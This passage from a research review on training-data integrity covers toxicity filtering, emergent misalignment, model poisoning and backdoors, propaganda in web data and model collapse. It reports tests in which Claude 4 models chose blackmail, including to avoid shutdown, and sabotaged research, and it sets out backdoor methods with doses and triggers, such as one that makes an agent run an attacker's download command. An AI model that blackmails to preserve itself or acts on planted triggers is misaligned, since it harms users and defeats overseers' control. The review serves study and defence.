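Here each v is a direction of length one, so the measure runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Suppose a model was trained on little abusive text, and its directions for toxicity and for an informal dialect overlap by 0.6. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.6 units away from the dialect. Training on more examples of abuse might help the model separate the two.

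Li and colleagues first tested this idea on a toy model with four dimensions and twelve concepts. When they gave it more examples of a rare concept, that concept's entanglement fell towards the average of the others. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxicity from the numbers inside the language models. Each probe used one attention head, a small component that combines information from different words. The probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none. This gain was modest, but more heads became very accurate, which matters because the researchers' method for reducing toxicity adjusts only the 30 most accurate heads.

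That method, called inference-time intervention, shifts those heads' outputs away from toxicity while the model generates text. With this steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic text than models trained on none, but past a certain share of 4chan text, toxicity rose again. The researchers tested a share of 25% to make sure they had passed the best level, and they do not recommend using it.

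The benefit appears only if somebody steers the model. A person who downloads an open-weight model could turn the steering off, leaving a more toxic model than filtering would have produced. 4chan also differs from C4 in style and subject, so toxicity may not be the only reason the extra text helped.

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering out biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. A protocol for modifying a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees it has little to build on. But a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words without any special facts, and it may need examples of abuse to learn what to avoid. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that a model trained without toxic pages has still seen most of the words in them, so it cannot recognize toxic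 text by its unfamiliar words.

### Good and bad conduct

Small amounts of bad data can affect a model's behaviour broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave harmful answers to these questions. The term "emergent misalignment" refers to this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour.

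The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same in both datasets, so a filter that checked only the code would have treated them alike. Only the surrounding conversation showed whether the assistant was deceiving someone or helping with a lesson.

Models may also learn how to behave from what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models' answers worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

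Anthropic studied the same possibility after its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests, for example to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Almost all of the relevant training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model could use tools and act on its own. Without training for that situation, the model seems to have fallen back on patterns from its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

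The team tried several kinds of extra fine-tuning data on Claude Sonnet 4. The next table gives the average rate of misconduct on three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Data added | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenes like the tests, where the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenes, where the AI also explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
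| More scenes with explanations | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice data had about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of test-like scenes but worked as well, even though the user faced the dilemma, not the AI. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. A model drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. When the team skipped the rewriting, misconduct rose to 19%.

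Training on scenes like the tests also generalised poorly, lowering misconduct on those tests without improving scores on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenes, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This is arguably worse than a method that fails outright, because most of the problem remains and the developer has lost a warning sign of it.

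Stories and documents did better in this respect. Models generated all of them, writing fiction about AIs that follow the constitution and documents that explain the constitution. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. A rate of 19% is still high, although the team expects more data to lower it further. The examples reflect one company's account of good conduct, and the tests do not measure how well that account represents the people who use the model.

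There is less evidence for removing bad examples of AI behaviour. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage, and Rathi and Radford expect their own results to extend to such text, but neither team tested this.

### Remove, label or add?

Removal makes most sense for precise knowledge that few documents contain and few people need. Knowledge of biological weapons fits this description better than knowledge of hacking, because people defending against hackers use the same skills. Even for weapons, a developer who removes whole documents should check what else was in them. Where the knowledge is useful to some people, Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. The developer could make the full model by further training the filtered one on the removed text.

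Labelling suits abusive text better than deletion does, because a developer who scores pages for toxicity can still train a model to recognise abuse. Labels would be poor protection against weapons knowledge, because the model still learns the material and, as Chen and colleagues point out, a user may be able to extract it. To improve a model's conduct, adding varied training examples with good explanations has worked better than adding examples that copy the test, but developers need separate audits to know whether the improvement carries over to other situations.

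Much of this advice comes from experiments on small models. The toxicity experiments used models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the token-filtering experiments used models with up to 1.8 billion. *Deep Ignorance* used models with up to 6.9 billion parameters that had not been trained as chatbots. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times larger than that, and its filter removed only a small part of the targeted skill. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

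## How much tampering does it take to corrupt a model?

The few examples that a filter misses are more dangerous if someone wrote them to change the model. Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Experiments published since October 2025 suggest that, for simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share, and that a few hundred can be enough. Planting a harmful behaviour that survives the rest of training seems to take far more.

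### Who can change the data

A threat model describes what an attacker can change, knows and wants. In most studies of pretraining poisoning, the attacker is an outsider who can publish text online but can't see the developer's code, choose which pages the crawler collects or alter the model after training. Fine-tuning data is usually better guarded, but developers often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Few researchers have studied how feasible that would be.

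Attackers also have different goals. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make a model worse at everything, such as by swapping labels, from backdoors, which leave its ordinary performance intact. An attacker may also want the model to repeat a false claim or favour a product whenever the subject comes up. Backdoors are the hardest of these to find by testing, because an ordinary test is unlikely to include the signal that triggers them.

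### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the dataset. They trained three models with each setup, 72 in total.

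The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The next table compares this share with an older assumption that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data.

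| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Because attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents, their work stays the same as the corpus grows, while the number of pages where poison could enter increases. If they needed a fixed percentage instead, larger corpora would be safer, because attacking the largest model would take 22 times as many documents as attacking the smallest. The defender's job also gets harder as the corpus grows, since 250 documents would be about one in 12.6 million of the 3.15 billion web documents that contributed to the final Olmo mix.

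Filters can still help when an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents would raise the number an attacker has to supply from 250 to about 25,000.

Adding more clean text dilutes the poison but does not weaken its effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Clean text also presumably teaches a model little about what should follow a phrase that hardly ever occurs in it, so it would not correct the false association.

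The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. The team resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a signal. Whether poisoned examples made up 0.1% or 5% of the data, success depended on how many of them the model had seen. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples that taught it to comply after a signal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

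### What the result leaves open

The researchers chose gibberish, a low-stakes behaviour, partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into a chatbot. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier studies found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safeguards.

When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned data had been spread through training, but they had only three cases, so they drew no general rule. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives fine-tuning.

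Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers must commit to their documents before anyone inspects the data or the model. This advantage exists only for developers who inspect the data or the model and know what to look for. Anthropic also thinks attackers were limited more by the difficulty of getting any particular document into a corpus than by the number of documents they needed.

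### How poison gets into web data

Many image datasets are lists of links, and each user downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that the content behind a link can change after a curator lists it, so a developer may download something other than the harmless photograph the curator checked.

A curator can close this gap by publishing a hash of each item, so that developers can reject anything that has changed. This check also rejects harmless corrections, and it cannot detect items that were poisoned before the curator listed them. Newly crawled pages have no earlier hash to compare with.

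Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues estimated that this text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, the Allen Institute's earlier corpus. The share would be much smaller in the corpus behind Olmo 3, where only 0.067% of the documents come from Wikipedia, but 6.5% of Wikipedia is still far more text than 250 documents.

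Most training text comes from the wider web, where filters remove much of what outsiders add. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text that strangers post on other people's websites would survive the Olmo 3 pipeline. They multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the crawled pages they examined carried such posts.
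- 71.9% of planted text survived when software extracted the readable text from a page.
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the rules, the language detector and the quality classifier.

The product is 0.13%. At that rate, someone who tried pages without knowing which ones accept posts would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 posts into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for automated software. They also note that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067%, although that comparison assumes someone tries every page in the crawl. They simulated the postings to avoid harming real sites, which may block more automated posts than the simulation assumed.

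Quality filters removed about half of the pages that reached them, but they did not single out the planted text. Pages with ordinary posts passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted posts. The filters score whole documents, so a bad post can pass if it appears on the same page as a good article. Graf and colleagues suggest treating visitors' posts separately from the article, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing crawls to see what has been added to a page.

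Less widely used languages are more vulnerable to tampering, because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of the text available in them. The multilingual corpus mC4 contains 600,000 tokens of Javanese, so an attacker who added 420,000 more would have supplied 41% of the resulting Javanese text.

### Does the poison survive later training?

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted text can make a model favour one company over another. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one of two companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and checked which company each model rated as the more likely answer. Poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 11.2 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the rise was only 2.3 points, which may be little more than noise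 because the test had 20 questions for each pair of companies. Smaller models kept more of the bias after fine-tuning.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made an agent run a command that would download and execute an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data and used clean data in the three later stages of training.

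With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained one type of signal and 10.5% of prompts that contained another. This measure makes the attack look more dependable than it is on any one attempt. If all prompts were equally susceptible and the attempts independent, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. But the measure is reasonable for judging risk, because an agent that many people use all day makes many attempts.

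Testing the agents on ordinary tasks would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones, and without the signal they gave the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The attack was much weaker at lower doses. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the largest agent gave the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison had a slightly lower rate, 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Hu and colleagues tested low doses only with the less effective type of signal, so we don't know how well the other type would have worked.

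By coincidence, three of these experiments used about half a million tokens of poison, which makes them easier to compare:

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Model parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a signal (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | 13 billion | Reliable after pretraining; fine-tuning not tested |
| Preference for a company (Graf and colleagues) | 520,000 | 1.3 billion | Up 11.2 points after pretraining, 2.3 after fine-tuning |
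| Malicious command after a signal (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 | 4 billion | 1.4% of prompts after all later training |

An amount of poison that reliably produced gibberish had only a small effect on targets more useful to an attacker once developers had finished training. The 250-document result therefore should not be taken as the number of documents that every attack needs.

The two studies that continued into later training found opposite effects of model size. Larger models lost more of the poison's effect in Graf and colleagues' experiments but kept more of it in Hu and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that a preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning reshapes, whereas clean fine-tuning may never touch a behaviour that appears only after a signal. If so, larger models would keep more of the signal-triggered behaviours, which are the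 ones that matter for security. Neither study tested models with more than 4 billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can solve the problem, because their documents read like ordinary text and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. They have more confidence in checking what an agent does. A developer can limit the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment or require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work even if no one knows what the signal is or which document it came from.

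### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in fine-tuning where adding clean examples made the poison stronger. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German words, for prompts that contained a certain signal. A fresh copy of the model trained on only these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists the model had written without the German instruction, a fresh copy trained on the combined set answered in German to 72% of prompts with the signal and to none without it.

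Longer training does not explain this, since training on the poisoned lists for as many steps still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simple regression:

trait = a × task + b × signal

Here the task is 1 if the prompt asks for numbers, the signal is 1 if the prompt contains it, and the trait is 1 for poisoned examples. In the poisoned data, the task and signal always occur together, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit equally well. Training tends to assign the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean examples have the task without the signal or the trait, which forces a to 0 and b to 1, so the signal alone then produces German.

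Adding clean data also made poisoning more effective in tests that did not use number lists. An image classifier trained on 500 marked, mislabelled digits made the intended mistake on 9.8% of other marked digits. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits, the rate rose to 60.5%. In another experiment, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers under a particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. The attacks still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the team added.

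Developers who check datasets one at a time can miss a backdoor. Someone could fine-tune a model on a suspicious dataset, see no change and approve the dataset, and the backdoor would appear only after a colleague combined it with other data of the same kind. Developers need to test the final mixture as well as its parts, and keep a record of what went into it.

### False facts and general damage

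Some poisoning works without a trigger. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of the Pile with medical misinformation. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines increased harmful output by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical tests, so a hospital could not have detected the poisoning from their scores.

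The proposed defence compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed content and false alarms, was 85.7%, which implies that about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The check doesn't depend on finding the poisoned documents, but its coverage is limited by what the database contains.

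An attacker may simply want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how general quality falls as the poisoned share of the data grows. In their training runs, the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how much removing poison helps. Removing nine tenths of the poison cuts Δ to a hundredth of its original value if a is 2, but only to nearly a third if a is 0.5.

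A proof shows that the exponent *a* should normally be 2 if the loss changes smoothly with the poisoned share. Clean training brings the model to a minimum of the loss, where the slope is almost zero, so a small change in the model's parameters raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of that change. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

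To explain this, Halder and colleagues built a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The probability of a value above t is t to the power −q, so a smaller q means more extremes. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when there are few clean examples per feature and 2 − 2/q when there are plenty. For q = 2, these are 0.5 and 1. When a feature has few clean examples, they can't outweigh even one poisoned example. If language models work similarly, a subject with only a few clean pages would be easier to corrupt than one with thousands.

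The theory suggests that the best way to measure tampering depends on the attacker's aim. The number of poisoned documents seems to matter most for a simple backdoor, while the poisoned share of the data seems to matter most for general damage. The theory isn't a test of the 250-document result, because it concerns average quality and not backdoors, and the link from the regression to real language models is still a hypothesis.

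### Propaganda, or just search results?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda in about a third of its tests. The network publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, so some researchers suspect that it writes for AI systems. Its claims could reach chatbots through training, but many chatbots also search the web while answering. Several of those tested linked to Pravda articles, which suggests they found the claims through live search.

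In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found much lower rates, with 5% of answers repeating disinformation and 8% referring to Pravda sites. The chatbots mostly referred to these sites when answering obscure questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The two audits' results differ partly because some of NewsGuard's questions were deliberately leading. Neither audit shows that propaganda changed a model through training. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search turned off, and ideally compare models trained with and without the articles.

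A prank from 2026 shows the difference between corrupting a model's training data and corrupting the web pages it draws on when answering. Members of a Reddit group invented a story that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. The search engine DuckDuckGo's AI answers then reported that Vance had infected President Trump, and that Trump had died too. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames both the campaign and the AI's tendency to invent connections between sources. The group had existed only since January, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). At least two of the models DuckDuckGo uses, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, so they could not have learned the story in training. The search engine can fix such an error by dropping a page from its results, whereas a developer might have to retrain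 a model that had learned it.

*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes peptide sellers who spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence AI answers and sell their products. Posts like these may later enter a pretraining corpus, even if their writers only meant to influence search.

Other activists are trying to damage training itself. A project called Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI crawlers an endless supply of code with hidden errors. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which its members consider a threat to humanity. An anonymous source told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies. By August, the Reddit group behind the rabies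 story had 46,000 followers, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement to make chatbots too unreliable to use.

The 250-document result is of limited help to these protesters, because they want models to get worse at everything, and general damage probably depends on the share of the training data they can reach. Developers can also run code to see whether it works, which makes faulty code easier to filter out than false prose. Landymore leaves open how many sites will join in and how easily companies will remove the material. The protesters' main targets can probably afford the best filters, so a volunteer project that trains on the same web pages may suffer more.

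## How do machine-made text and errors contaminate data without an attacker?

Most people who publish machine-made text are presumably not trying to influence AI training, but their pages enter the same crawls as everyone else's. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a sample of 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl's archives, that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. A developer who trains on recent crawls is therefore training partly on the output of earlier models. The 24% includes pages where a chatbot only tidied the wording, so it does not measure how much of the web is unreliable.

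### Losing the rare cases

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, a decline that occurs when each model in a chain learns from text that the previous one generated. Early on, a model loses information about rare cases. Later, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

Suppose 1% of the sentences in a collection are in a certain dialect, and a model learns this proportion perfectly. It then writes 100 independent sentences, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. Then the next model never sees the dialect and never writes it, so no later model in the chain can learn it. If the dialect survives the first round, it can still be lost in a later one, so the chance that it has disappeared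 rises to about 53% after two rounds and more than 70% after five.

Nothing in this example favours the standard language. The dialect's share stays at 1% on average, but in any one chain it moves up and down randomly, and it can't recover once it reaches zero. If the chain runs long enough, one variety replaces the other, with a 99% chance that the dialect disappears.

A hundred sentences is a very small sample. With 10,000 sentences, the dialect would almost certainly survive the first round, but a phrase found in only one of them would have the same 37% chance of disappearing. A large corpus can therefore preserve a dialect while losing its rarest words and constructions. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) points out that these often make a dialect distinctive.

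Real models also make errors because they can't represent every pattern and training doesn't find the best possible fit. Shumailov and colleagues tested the whole process by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, having it generate a dataset of the same size, and repeating with the generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, but by the fifth generation the text was about something "translated into more than 100" languages. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some strange text that it would never have produced. The researchers generated the data with beam search, which favours likely continuations, so chance in sampling was probably not the only reason that unusual text disappeared.

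### Keeping the real data

In that experiment, keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round reduced the damage to a minor loss. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested keeping all the data from earlier rounds, which they argue is more realistic because new web pages mostly add to old ones instead of replacing them. They trained chains of small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but did as well as the first model or better when the output was added to it.

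They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. The next table gives the approximate error after several rounds, as a multiple of the first model's error.

| What each model trains on | Sum that sets the error | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 10 | 100 |
| Only synthetic data, but more of it each round | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 2.9 | 5.2 |
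| The real data and all synthetic data so far | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | at most 1.5 | at most 1.6 |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many rounds there are. In the middle row the error grows slowly but without limit, so more data does not prevent collapse if none of it is real.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing real and synthetic data generally leaves some collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether errors keep growing from round to round. *Strong Model Collapse* instead compared a mixture with an equal amount of purely real data, and found that the mixture was worse. A developer could therefore see no deterioration from one model to the next and still have a worse model than real data would have produced. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulating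 data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, but that collapse can happen arbitrarily fast without them.

A limit on the average error also does little to protect rare cases. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces, models trained on all the earlier data along with the new still generated both men and women, but no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories. A general collapse does not look imminent, since language models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web, but the loss of something as minor as glasses would be much harder to notice.

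Filtering can bring collapse back even if the developer keeps the real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers an organisation that checks synthetic data against its own records. Suppose a hospital with mostly elderly patients generates 1,000 artificial patient records each round, keeps the 200 that look most like its own, and adds them to its training data. A realistic record of a child would usually fail this check. Qiao and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the variety in the accumulated data then shrinks towards zero. The original records remain, but make up a smaller and smaller share of that data. The researchers reduced the problem by having several organisations build a shared reference without exchanging raw data.

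### What synthetic data does to minorities

Groups can disappear from the data, as in the dialect example, but they can also be misrepresented while still in it. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on about 28,000 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated this five times. In one version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it was given three real examples and wrote whole biographies.

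After each round, the researchers tested how often the model recognised the professions of men and women in real biographies. Their gap score is based on the squared differences between the two rates, so a higher score means a larger gap. They also gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Round | Gap, continued biographies | MMLU | Gap, whole biographies | MMLU |
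|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

In the first round, the gap grew by about a fifth while general knowledge hardly changed, which supports the main claim that bias increases before the usual signs of collapse. Existing stereotypes also became stronger. The model was already better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones, and these differences widened.

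The results from later rounds are less clear. In the second version, the gap returned almost to where it started, perhaps because the model was becoming worse for everyone. The researchers stress that perplexity kept improving while bias grew, but they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so the improvement may mean only that the synthetic biographies were becoming easier to predict. The study covers one small model, one language and one kind of bias, and nobody knows whether larger models behave the same way.

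A single round of synthetic data can also represent some groups less accurately than others. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used several methods to create synthetic versions of US census data, and every method reproduced the data on Black people less faithfully. Methods that could represent more complex patterns tended to be more accurate and more even across groups. Even a perfectly faithful generator would reproduce any under-representation in the original data, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes.

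Developers can instead use a generator to make more examples of a small group. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) calls this more flexible than duplicating existing examples or discarding those from larger groups. But the generated examples tend to cluster around the few real ones they are based on, as one of the interviewed practitioners warned, unless the generator has learned about the group from other data.

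Training on machine-made text seems to work for some dialects of English, which large models have already seen. *DialectLLM* (2026) generated conversations in several of them and used the results for further training. The trained models became better at tasks involving dialect, including with text that people had written naturally. Linguists who were native speakers also reviewed what a model should say, and judged that it should understand but not imitate as many as 90% of the dialect features in one database. Without such checks, a developer who added dialect text could have produced a chatbot that mimics its users.

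### The languages with the least text

For many languages, the real data that should protect against collapse is in poor condition. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had people read samples from 205 single-language corpora in five public collections. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others less than half of the sentences were acceptable. Some corpora were labelled as the wrong language. Quality was worst for languages with little data. One of the collections was mC4, the source of the 600,000 Javanese tokens mentioned earlier, so even that small figure may overstate the amount of good text.

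Machine translation is a large part of the problem, and it began long before chatbots. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) matched 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages with their translations, using web crawls from 2017 to 2020, and found that 57.1% of these sentences existed in three or more languages. That figure covers only sentences that had a translation, though it is often misread as a share of the whole web. In English, just 9.4% of all sentences had a translation.

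Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for those in the ten languages with the least. Sentences that appeared in eight or more languages had worse translations than those in only two, which suggests that software produced the translations. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in smaller languages. Their reasoning is plausible but indirect, because they measured translation quality only between large languages such as English, German and Chinese.

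The choice of what to translate makes this worse. Opinion and conversation made up 22.5% of the English sentences that existed in two languages, but 40.1% of those that existed in eight or more. Many came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as one with six tips for new boat owners, and that probably existed to earn advertising revenue. A model trained on such text could learn a language from clumsy translations of low-value American articles, which contain little about the places where people speak that language.

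Volunteers for four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Wikipedia may be one of the largest sources of text in a small language, so translation software can learn from its own mistakes when people use it to write articles and crawlers collect them. Wikipedia usually counts as good text, and some quality filters use it as their standard, so a record that lists Wikipedia as the source of these articles would be accurate but give a false impression of their quality.

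Wikipedia's communities have since taken some action. According to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, that edition was shut down because only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, though the language has about 60,000 speakers, and because translation tools had often filled articles with nonsense that could misrepresent the language. In March 2026, *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) relayed a report that editors had restricted paid translators whose AI tools were adding invented content to articles. The Inuit developers described in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) want language technology to remain under their community's control.

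For these languages, poor integrity and poor coverage are one problem, because the few documents available are often the least reliable. If half of a 600,000-token corpus is badly translated, a developer can keep that half and teach the model errors, or remove it and be left with 300,000 tokens. Neither choice adds good text, which only people who know the language can reliably provide.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that model collapse will reach poorer communities first because their languages will have a higher share of synthetic text. They reason that anyone can generate AI text cheaply, while human writing online depends on money and internet access. They are responding to an earlier paper by Schaeffer and others, which argued that humanity might train trillions of models before noticing collapse. That estimate assumes plenty of real data, which many languages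 lack.

The evidence so far is thin. Jarvis and colleagues ran a preliminary test with GPT-2, an old and mostly English model. Generated text shifted Swedish and Polish the most, although neither is especially scarce online. Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English-only pages (32.8%) than on pages with no English (17.0%). This seems to contradict the prediction, but the second group combines German and Japanese with the smallest languages. Their method also assumes that pages from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so it would not count older machine translation.

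### Traits that leave no visible trace

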